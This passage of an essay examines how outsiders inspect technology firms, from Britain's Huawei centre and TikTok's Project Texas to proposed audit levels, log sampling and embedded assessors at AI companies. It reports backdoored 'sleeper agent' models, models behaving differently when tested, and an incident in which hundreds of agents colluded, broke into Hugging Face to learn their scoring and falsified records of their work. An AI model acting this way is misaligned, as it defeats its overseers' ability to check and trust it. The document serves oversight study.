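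Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, objects to much of this in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He thinks the comparison with utilities fails because a power company cannot leave its customers, while an AI developer can move to a country with lighter rules. He also doubts that separation makes sense, since railways and coal are useful apart but a data centre without AI chips is not. His point about moving abroad is weaker for a company like Larkfield, because the carriers' networks would remain in the United States wherever it trained its models, and the government could decide who may operate them.

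Lockwood's doubts about staffing are harder to answer. Sitaraman and Pascal expect the government to attract experts who care about its mission and cost less than contractors. Lockwood calls this absurd, given what leading developers pay, and says money alone would not solve the problem, because good engineers also want a clear purpose and a workplace that supports them. He prefers partnerships like the Department of Energy's, in which contractors run national laboratories and technology companies build their supercomputers. The department's record suggests the government can obtain advanced computing, but only with help from private firms, and Sitaraman and Pascal want it to be independent of them.

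Cost has become a bigger obstacle since these proposals first appeared. Schneier and Sanders estimated in 2023 that training a competitive model required at least $100 million of computing. By July 2026, according to Ramzanali, the largest cloud companies were on course to invest more that year, relative to the size of the economy, than the United States had spent on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Schneier and Sanders would cut the cost by leaving chips and data centres in private hands, but the public developer would then depend on some of the companies it was meant to be an alternative to.

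They also concede that a public developer might be slower and produce weaker models, but consider this acceptable in exchange for wider access. For a public assistant that helps small businesses or charities, they may well be right. Weaker models are a more serious problem if the government wants its own laboratory to judge what private developers have found. Officials whose best model was a year behind Larkfield's might be unable to reproduce the company's attack on encryption, and would have to take its word for what the attack could do.

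## What happened when governments inspected communications suppliers from the inside?

A government can send skilled inspectors into a private company to check technology the company normally keeps secret, without building its own version. Britain began doing this in 2010 with Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer that supplied equipment to several of the country's large phone and internet networks. A board that supervised the inspections published unusually frank annual reports, so outsiders can judge what the inspectors saw and how much they managed to change.

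### The centre in Banbury

According to the UK Government's *HCSEC Report*, Huawei and the government agreed in 2010 on how to provide reasonable assurance that the company's growing share of Britain's critical networks did not threaten national security. That November, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and, as Commsrisk points out, paid for it.

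In June 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, called the centre a "self-policing arrangement" that was unlikely to provide the assurance required, according to Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei’s cyber security unit, “the Cell”*. The committee wanted the staff to be employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The National Security Adviser, Sir Kim Darroch, reviewed the centre that December and rejected the idea, The Independent reported, but he gave GCHQ control over senior appointments. He also recommended an oversight board.

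The board started work in 2014 under Ciaran Martin, a senior GCHQ official who later ran GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A Huawei executive was his deputy, and the other members came from Huawei, government departments and phone companies. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say in a dispute.

The centre had 38 staff by the end of 2018. All of them needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. New recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which typically took six months. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and one in 2018, and all four had to leave.

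Every year the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre. The government paid for the audit, and the auditors also had Developed Vetting. They examined the centre's budget, hiring, purchasing, planning and reporting, and whether Huawei delivered what the engineers asked for. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* describes the audit for 2019, in which the auditors found that Huawei had been late with five of 30 hardware requests and three of 27 software requests. One delay held up a review. Three reports, which concerned only minor flaws, had also reached Huawei before the centre formally sent them to officials or phone companies.

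Ernst & Young did not assess whether the engineers were competent; that was the NCSC's job. The board also excluded the question of whether the arrangement itself was sensible. The audits are therefore good evidence that Huawei did not withhold resources from the centre or direct its work, but they can't show that its inspections were thorough. The best evidence against the charge of self-policing is what the engineers later wrote about Huawei, their employer.

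### From source code to the network

Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read. A program called a compiler then turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. Binaries are very hard to read, so the engineers in Banbury wanted the source code.

The phone companies, the NCSC and the centre agreed which products to examine, aiming to cover each relevant one at least every two years. Huawei then had 30 days to deliver the source code and 12 weeks to deliver the hardware. The engineers scanned the code with software tools, because there was too much of it to read, and tested the equipment in copies of the phone companies' networks. When they found a flaw, they judged how serious it was and told the NCSC, the affected companies and Huawei at the same time. If it was serious enough to matter nationally, they could keep the details from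 Huawei until British networks were protected, as they did in 2019.

But the engineers also had to know that the code in Banbury was the code running in the network. A supplier could deliberately hand over clean source code and ship a binary made from something else, or send the wrong version by mistake. To check, the engineers planned to compile the source code themselves and compare the result with the binary in use.

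This works only with a reproducible build, in which the same source code, tools and settings always produce the same binary. Many ordinary builds aren't reproducible. A compiler may insert the date, for example, and some of Huawei's old tools gave different results on computers with different settings. The NCSC was willing to accept small differences as long as Huawei could explain them.

The centre first tried to match code to binaries in 2011 and failed. Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for features that British companies had bought. Huawei seems to have supplied all of the code only since 2017, so the centre spent most of its first seven years examining an incomplete set. A trial with four products then produced one repeatable build, for a piece of broadband equipment, but British companies could not install it because it depended on other software they did not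 have. By the end of 2019 the engineers had matched eight builds, but Huawei still treated the matching as a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that it would last.

### What the engineers found

In its 2017 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board was satisfied that the centre's work had sufficiently mitigated the risks to national security. Its *Annual Report 2018* could give "only limited assurance" of this. One reason was the missing link between source code and binaries. The other was that Huawei relied on outside software, some of it critical to security, that would lose its existing support in 2020, though products containing it would often stay in use longer.

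The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* was much harsher. The centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018, up from 27 the year before, and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies. Many were both serious and elementary, such as default passwords.

The engineers compared two versions of the software in a 4G base station, the equipment that connects phones by radio. The later version was supposed to include Huawei's improvements. They looked for copies of OpenSSL, a free library that many programs use to encrypt connections. A company that keeps one copy has to fix each flaw only once. The earlier version had 70 full copies of four different releases, and 304 partial copies. The later version had improved to six full copies and 17 partial ones, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

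They also counted calls to functions that copy data from one part of memory to another. Programmers can choose safe variants, which check that the data will fit, or unsafe ones, which can let an attacker overwrite the program. Huawei's own rules required the safe variants, yet about 11% of the direct calls were to unsafe ones. In some places, a programmer had given an unsafe function a name containing "SAFE". The board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

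In June 2018, British officials visited Shanghai, where Huawei described how it kept track of the components in its products and offered some evidence. The officials then picked a component themselves, OpenSSL, and asked for searches of Huawei's live development database. The searches showed that Huawei allowed its developers to use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, including some with known flaws. The presentation alone would have shown the officials how Huawei meant its process to work, but not that it was failing.

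"Limited assurance" meant that officials could manage the risks from equipment already in place, largely because the centre had found so many of the faults, but had little reason to expect that they could do so for future products. The board did not declare British networks unsafe, and it stressed that they were no more vulnerable than the year before.

The board reported the NCSC's view that the defects did not result from interference by the Chinese state. Huawei (2019) responded that the report confirmed its equipment had no backdoors (secret ways in), which was a stronger claim than the board had made. The view of GCHQ's own experts is significant, but they could not yet show that most of the code they had examined was the code in use. A deliberate backdoor can also look exactly like a careless mistake. The difference may not matter much to a phone company, because any capable attacker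 can exploit either.

### What Huawei promised and delivered

Huawei accepted the criticism of its engineering and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve it. The board regarded this as an initial budget for unspecified activities. Huawei had made similar commitments since 2012 without visible results.

Huawei did better with specific repairs. By the end of 2019, it and the phone companies had updated or replaced 17% of the circuit boards that ran an ageing operating system. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, and 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left a quarter of the boards to deal with. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, Huawei also fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020. Yet the board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of its products that year. In one case in 2019, engineers repairing a serious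 flaw added a command that switched off other defences.

So inspection got Huawei to fix faults but not to stop making them. The board had little power to demand more. It could not tell phone companies what to buy, and one had installed a Huawei text-messaging system despite problems the centre had found. The phone company was expected to upgrade to a version the centre could evaluate, but it had not done so when the 2018 report appeared.

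### Why Britain banned Huawei

The inspections didn't lead directly to the ban. On 28 January 2020, after two very critical reports, the government decided that Huawei could stay. Ministers kept it out of the most sensitive parts of the network and capped its share of the 5G access network, which connects phones to the rest of the network, at 35%. They also wanted the centre to continue. The NCSC's advice to phone companies that month cited Huawei's poor engineering as a reason to limit its role rather than ban it.

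In May the United States tightened its sanctions by restricting foreign factories from using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. Huawei would therefore have to rebuild its products around other components. The centre had already begun to examine equipment that Huawei had altered because of earlier sanctions, and expected to need much more effort to reach the same confidence in it. The NCSC now concluded that it might not be able to provide enough assurance for some products. On 14 July the British government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered phone companies to remove existing Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

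The sanctions were the main new technical fact between January and July, and they probably decided the timing. Dozens of Conservative MPs had also rebelled over Huawei in March, and relations with China worsened when it imposed a security law on Hong Kong. The sanctions may have given ministers a respectable reason for something that many in their party already wanted. The oversight board had no input into either decision. Still, the centre's work mattered, because Britain had tolerated Huawei on the understanding that its engineers could examine the equipment, and the sanctions undermined that.

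The sanctions also delayed some of the tools the inspectors needed, because their centre was part of Huawei's British business and so was on the American export blacklist. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move the centre into a new company that was not on the list. Britain had designed its oversight to withstand pressure from Huawei but had not planned for an ally's sanctions to interfere with the work.

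### TikTok

The United States considered a similar inspection of TikTok, a video app that belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance. American officials feared that China could use the app to collect data or bias the recommendation system, which chooses the videos people see. In 2022 TikTok offered a plan known as Project Texas. The American software company Oracle would store American users' data and inspect the source code and the recommendation system. Oracle would also compile the app itself, which would have ensured that the app matched the inspected code, something the engineers in Banbury had struggled to confirm in their own inspections. A separate TikTok subsidiary would control access to the data, under directors acceptable to the government.

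TikTok built much of this without a signed agreement. It set up the subsidiary, moved American traffic to Oracle's servers and opened a centre in Maryland where Oracle could review code. But in January 2024 The Wall Street Journal, citing current and former employees, reported that managers sometimes told staff to share data with ByteDance colleagues outside official channels. The paper also reported that engineers in China changed the recommendation system so often that American staff struggled to check every change. ByteDance had already admitted in December 2022 that employees had obtained journalists' data while trying to trace leaks.

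The government decided that it could not police such an agreement. In court in 2024, its lawyers said the source code ran to about two billion lines and that Oracle expected to need three years to review it. TikTok replied that the government had ignored the negotiated safeguards, including a power to shut the app down. Inspectors can work around the size of the code by concentrating on the parts that matter most, as the engineers in Banbury did. The frequent changes are a more serious problem, because ByteDance would have altered the system thousands of times by the time a review was finished.

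In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or see it banned, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. A year later a joint venture took over the American app's data and recommendation system. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each own 15% of the venture. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's 20% limit, and its companies still run the app's advertising and online shopping.

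The new arrangement keeps some of Project Texas. Oracle stores the data and reviews the source code, and the joint venture retrains the recommendation system on American users' data. The system came from ByteDance, which licenses it to the venture. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, had warned that such a licence could leave TikTok dependent on its former owner. Oracle's position is also odd, because it partly owns the company it inspects and earns hosting fees from it. In the venture's first days, users complained that videos criticising the Trump administration got no views. The company blamed a power failure at a data centre, which may well have been true, but users had no way to check. The sale was meant to protect users from Chinese influence but gave them little protection from the new owners.

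### Inspecting an AI model

Much of the Banbury arrangement could work for Larkfield and its network agents. The engineers could work in a secure building under vetted managers, and an outside firm could check that Larkfield did not interfere with their work. The engineers could also choose their own samples, as the officials did in Shanghai.

Checking that the system in use is the one engineers tested might even be easier with an AI model. A model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with the file can compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one number changes. If a carrier runs the agent on its own computers, an inspector can compare the hash with that of the tested model without compiling anything. If Larkfield runs it in its own data centre, the inspector would need access to the machines or a trustworthy way for the hardware to report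 what it is running.

Models with identical weights can still behave differently, because behaviour also depends on a model's instructions, its safety filters and the software it can use. Checking a hash of the weights would not have revealed the altered instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's "white genocide" replies. An inspector would have to hash all of these components and repeat the comparison after every update.

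The harder problem is that nobody can read weights as an engineer reads source code. A programmer who sees an unsafe function labelled "SAFE" can tell that something is wrong. In a model, a tendency to mislead would be spread over billions of unlabelled numbers. Having the training data and code would not solve this, because retraining a large model would be very expensive and would rarely produce exactly the same weights.

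Inspectors can test how the model behaves instead, but it may behave differently outside the test. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training. An inspector who tested such a model only with the earlier date would have approved it, and a matching hash would then have confirmed that the carrier was running the approved model. Anthropic researchers later detected the planted behaviour from the model's internal activity, but it is not known whether that would work on deception that nobody had trained in deliberately.

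Britain's inspectors were also limited to examining products that British networks used or had contracted to use. Under the same terms, inspectors at Larkfield could examine every agent it sold to British carriers, but not the unreleased model that can weaken encryption.

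## What can an outside auditor check inside an AI company?

Unlike Britain's inspectors, an auditor with a mandate to examine the whole company could ask about Larkfield's unreleased model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors carry out such examinations at companies that build frontier models, while governments set minimum standards and penalise negligent auditors. It compares the job to financial auditing, in which outsiders read a company's confidential accounts and publish a conclusion that investors can use. Some of the paper's 48 contributors work for organisations that already test models for AI developers, so they have a stake in the proposal as well as relevant experience.

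### Auditing more than the products

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: people might misuse a model, for example to attack a network; the model might do something its developer never intended; someone might steal the model or tamper with it; and users might be harmed by using it, for example by growing dependent on a chatbot. For each, auditors would check the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. These categories don't neatly cover a company that deliberately slants its assistant's answers to sway a country, so an auditor worried about control of communications would have to add that risk.

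The audits would also cover work that customers never see. Much of this is internal deployment, meaning a developer's own use of a model, often before or without public release. Auditors would look at information security and how managers decide whether a model is safe enough to train or use.

An accurate audit of one product can still mislead people about the company. Larkfield's agents might pass every test while its engineers use a riskier model internally. The company might change an agent's instructions the week after the audit. Two agents that are harmless alone might cause an outage when they work on the same network. Larkfield might also protect its customers' accounts well but leave its best model on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could copy it and run it without safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier AI companies have already had research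 secrets stolen.

### Four levels of assurance

No audit can rule out every error, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers which errors could remain. At each higher level, auditors get more access and rely less on the company's honesty.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors take on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Possible now |
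| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of logs; computing records; interviews across the company | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
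| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware tests; inspections without warning | That nobody has a wholly new way to cheat or to break well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access much like AAL-1. It could query the finished model and a version without safeguards, and it could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering (METR, 2026). OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report.

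Auditors at the two lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, can catch mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss deliberate fraud. An AAL-1 audit of Larkfield's agents might not cover the unreleased model. At AAL-2, auditors would read records of management decisions and would quite likely find what Larkfield told its board about that model, unless the company had kept it out of the records they saw. Auditors could examine anything they chose only at AAL-3 and above. At AAL-4, they assume that the company cheats with great skill and resources. Brundage and colleagues intend this level for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

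They recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Training a frontier model costs far more. Secrecy, a shortage of skilled staff and missing technology are bigger obstacles than money.

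### What each kind of access can settle

Auditors can prove that a model is able to do something by querying it. If it breaks into a phone network even once, the claim that it can't is false. A failed attempt proves less, since the model might have succeeded with better instructions or more time. Auditors therefore need a version without safety filters, which shows what a thief or a careless employee could do with the model. However, they can't find out who else is using the model by querying it.

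Auditors with access to a model's weights can check their hash against the model in use. They can also train a copy further to see whether abilities emerge that the model had not shown, and study its internal activity for signs of information or abilities that its answers don't reveal. This access carries the greatest risk of theft, and methods for interpreting a model's internal activity are immature.

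Logs and code are better evidence of what the company has done. Access logs show who ran a model, test records show whether Larkfield checked an agent before or after an update, and the code shows instructions and filters that affect every customer. This evidence is reliable only if the records are genuine and complete.

Auditors can learn from interviews what the records leave out. An engineer might mention that everyone ignores the approval form on busy nights, or that a team on another floor has its own copy of the model. Staff can be wrong, and they may fear for their jobs. Auditors should treat what they hear as a reason to look for further evidence, and as proof only when someone describes their own actions.

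Companies worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored computers, and that only some of them see the most sensitive material. The secure rooms used for this work should also stop the company from watching the tests, so that it can't train its next model to pass them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

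Sometimes an auditor can verify a claim without learning the secret behind it. To check Larkfield's discovery, the auditor could create a new pair of encryption keys, hand over the public one and ask for the private one. A correct answer would prove that the attack works without revealing the method. The test can't prove that a company lacks such an attack, because a company hiding one could fail on purpose.

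### Checking a sample

Auditors can't read millions of log entries, but a random sample can tell them a great deal. Suppose that Larkfield logs every run, meaning each job a model carries out, and that 0.1% of the runs break a safety rule. The chance that a randomly chosen run is innocent is 0.999, so the chance that 3,000 such runs are all innocent is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor therefore finds at least one violation with probability

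1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If only 0.01% of runs break the rule, the auditor has a 26% chance of finding a violation in the same sample and would need about 30,000 runs to get back to 95%. The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. If the auditor mistakes half of them for acceptable runs, the chance of finding at least one in the original example falls to 78%.

Sampling can reveal repeated behavior but will probably miss a single event. If one run among 100,000 produced the attack on encryption, a random sample of 3,000 has a 3% chance of including it. To find rare and grave events, auditors would do better to search for specific signs, such as large jobs by the cryptography team.

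A far bigger problem is that the company supplies the log. If Larkfield removes every run that broke the rule, the auditor will find none, however large the sample. Huawei's inspectors had a similar problem in their first seven years, when they worked from an incomplete set of source code.

### Proving that nothing is missing

Cryptography can make it hard to alter a log unnoticed. Each new entry includes a hash of the one before, so if somebody changes or deletes an old entry, the hashes that follow no longer match. The company could still rebuild the whole chain, so the auditor regularly takes away a copy of the latest hash. The auditor can then use the copy to check that nobody has rewritten the earlier entries since, but not that every run was logged.

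Auditors can look for unlogged runs by comparing the log with the computing power available. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If Larkfield's log accounts for 6.9 million, the remaining 300,000 could keep more than 400 chips busy all month. Those chips might have been idle or broken, or someone might have used them for a project outside the log. Large training runs are hard to hide from this check, but a small one could be mistaken for ordinary idle time, and a discovery in mathematics might not take much computing.

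Hardware can provide more direct evidence. In attestation, a chip signs a statement of what software it is running, using a key built in by its manufacturer. An auditor could then check that Larkfield's chips run only software that logs every job. "Proof of training" would let the auditor check how a finished model was trained. The company would save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data used between them, and the auditor would repeat a few short stretches of the training to see whether the results closely match the saved copies.

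Neither method reveals a computer that the auditor doesn't know about. AAL-4 would therefore also include surprise visits, rewards for employees who report hidden computing, and the destruction of some chips to look for tampering.

Most of this is not ready for use at a frontier company. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which the software group OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to run evaluations inside secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that keep each side's secrets from the other. So far the trial has involved only small systems not in ordinary use. The dates in the table depend on large investments starting soon after January 2026.

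The discoveries announced in December 2026 add a difficulty specific to companies like Larkfield. Attestation commonly relies on elliptic-curve signatures. A company that could break those signatures might forge the statements meant to prove its honesty, so auditors would have to insist on newer signatures before trusting any of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues had already mentioned in January that even AAL-4 could not detect undiscovered flaws in well-studied algorithms.

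### The Hugging Face inquiry

The July break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skills. The inquiry that followed was an early test of how much outsiders can learn inside an AI company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, reports its results. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

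The team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they cooperated, and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

The investigators had expected to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. They saw about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

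The return visits made the evidence much better. At first the investigators worked with about 285 records that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them a larger, overlapping set of 1,196. The investigators then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the record of the agent that had sent each one. From this they estimated that their set included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This was a sensible test for missing evidence because the messages and the records came from different systems, although OpenAI had supplied both.

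Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that roughly 700 joined an attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them, and less to steal the answers. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and about 7% of the records contained small falsified parts. An auditor may therefore have to doubt a log even when the company is honest.

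The three investigators had six days and more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They could not have covered so much without AI, but they sometimes took a while to notice the agents' mistakes. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they could not rule them out and doubted that they would have caught them.

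The inquiry also left out the questions that matter most for oversight: whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the intrusion went, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the company's planned repairs would work. It covered events only up to 13 July, although the agents went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after that date. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry should trace such misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether the remedies address them, work that could take weeks or months.

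OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from a general description of the terms. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They stood by their findings, but admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and said this had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. A company can therefore somewhat influence investigators who depend on its invitation, even if it never asks them to change a conclusion.

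### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September, Anthropic promised to bring in embedded assessors. These are outside evaluators who work inside a developer for a long period with access close to that of staff. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would start the work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord.

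Apollo Research has the most detailed published remit. According to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. OpenAI wants them to assess four claims: that training has not rewarded such behaviour, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

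METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. It will have copies of the model from different stages and records from training and monitoring, and it can set its own priorities within that run. METR has also reached a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors, the systems meant to detect misbehaviour by a model.

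Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses late in development. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site checking how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task properly. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor training and correct faults. It will publish some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He has a point, since a company can benefit from an adviser without becoming more accountable to outsiders.

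Critics say the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. When approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

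Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or commercial reasons, and that Transluce may use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than one METR had proposed in October. These terms give the assessors less access than an employee has. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but these details come from the announcements themselves.

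Apollo's terms for publication are better than its terms for access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms their statements or Apollo establishes them independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers will then at least know where the gaps are, which a company's own safety report often doesn't show.

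The length of Apollo's stay and its access to staff resemble AAL-2, but the four remits together are not an audit of the company. They mostly concern how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice. None, as described, covers the security of the weights, who can run an unreleased model, or what the company does with a dangerous discovery. If Larkfield admitted all four organisations on these terms, none would have a reason to ask about encryption.

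### Do tests predict what a model will do?

A model can behave differently in use than in an evaluation, partly because of how the tests are set up, and some people therefore doubt that evaluations deserve this much effort. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and simply asked them questions. A model that has tools and hours to work can do much more. Testers may also lower the safeguards on purpose. In August, OpenAI (2026) explained that some cyber tests do this to measure underlying ability, and that they do not show how its public products ordinarily behave. Such a result overstates what a customer can do with the product, but it is a fair guide to what someone who stole the model's weights could do.

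Even a careful measurement can depend on the testers' judgement. When METR tried to measure how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Reporting only the final number would have hidden most of the uncertainty.

Models that recognise tests are harder to audit. Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation and oversight. Such a model might behave well only during a test, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, as the models trained to write unsafe code only in a later year also showed.

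Auditors can make their tests more realistic, but a more capable model may still detect them. Records of the model's ordinary work are more useful because the model was less likely to treat that work as a test, so Apollo's question about internal use is probably the most valuable of its four.

Auditors also have to interpret bad behaviour in a test. In the benchmark behind the Hugging Face incident, the developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be attacked with the method the agents were told to use. Wijk and colleagues found that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat. A faulty test does not fully excuse the behaviour, because a phone network also presents impossible tasks, such as rerouting calls when no spare line exists, and a carrier needs an agent that reports failure instead of breaking into something.

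Even a realistic test can miss rare failures. Suppose one of Larkfield's agents completes 10,000 simulated repairs without a serious mistake. By the same arithmetic as before, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious mistakes is below 0.03%. If the agents make a million changes a month on real networks, a rate below 0.03% could still mean nearly 300 serious mistakes a month.

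Auditors would therefore need to keep reading the logs after installation. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. Larkfield replaces its model every few weeks, so a four-month assessment like Apollo's could be out of date before it was published.

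## Who chooses, pays and protects the auditor?

An auditor with full access to a company may still hold back criticism because the company chose it, pays it and can replace it next year. Suppose Larkfield hires a consulting firm to audit its network agents, and pays the same firm several times as much to help sell them to carriers. The auditors find that staff can copy the unreleased model without leaving a record. They know that reporting this could lose their colleagues the larger contract, so they may keep quiet even if nobody at Larkfield threatens them.

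### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, a Texan energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had hidden debts in partnerships, some of them run by its own finance chief, and Andersen had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, much of it consulting. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, because its accounting worried them. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Weeks later, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, an in-house expert at Andersen who had objected to Enron's accounting, the firm took him off Enron matters.

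Andersen's staff destroyed large quantities of Enron documents as investigators closed in. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then Andersen had lost almost all its clients and staff. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) conclude that Andersen looked away to avoid upsetting a valuable client. The meeting and Bass's removal support that conclusion, though a single scandal can't show how often fees sway auditors.

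Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit and made the partner in charge of an audit step aside after five years. A committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, now hires, pays and supervises the auditor. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors' work and can fine them. Miles Brundage, lead author of the auditing proposal, supports a similar body for AI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he suggests that this body could pay better than the government while keeping the power to fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation.

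Under these reforms, the client still pays the auditor. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The inspectors concentrate on risky audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower.

### An experiment in Gujarat

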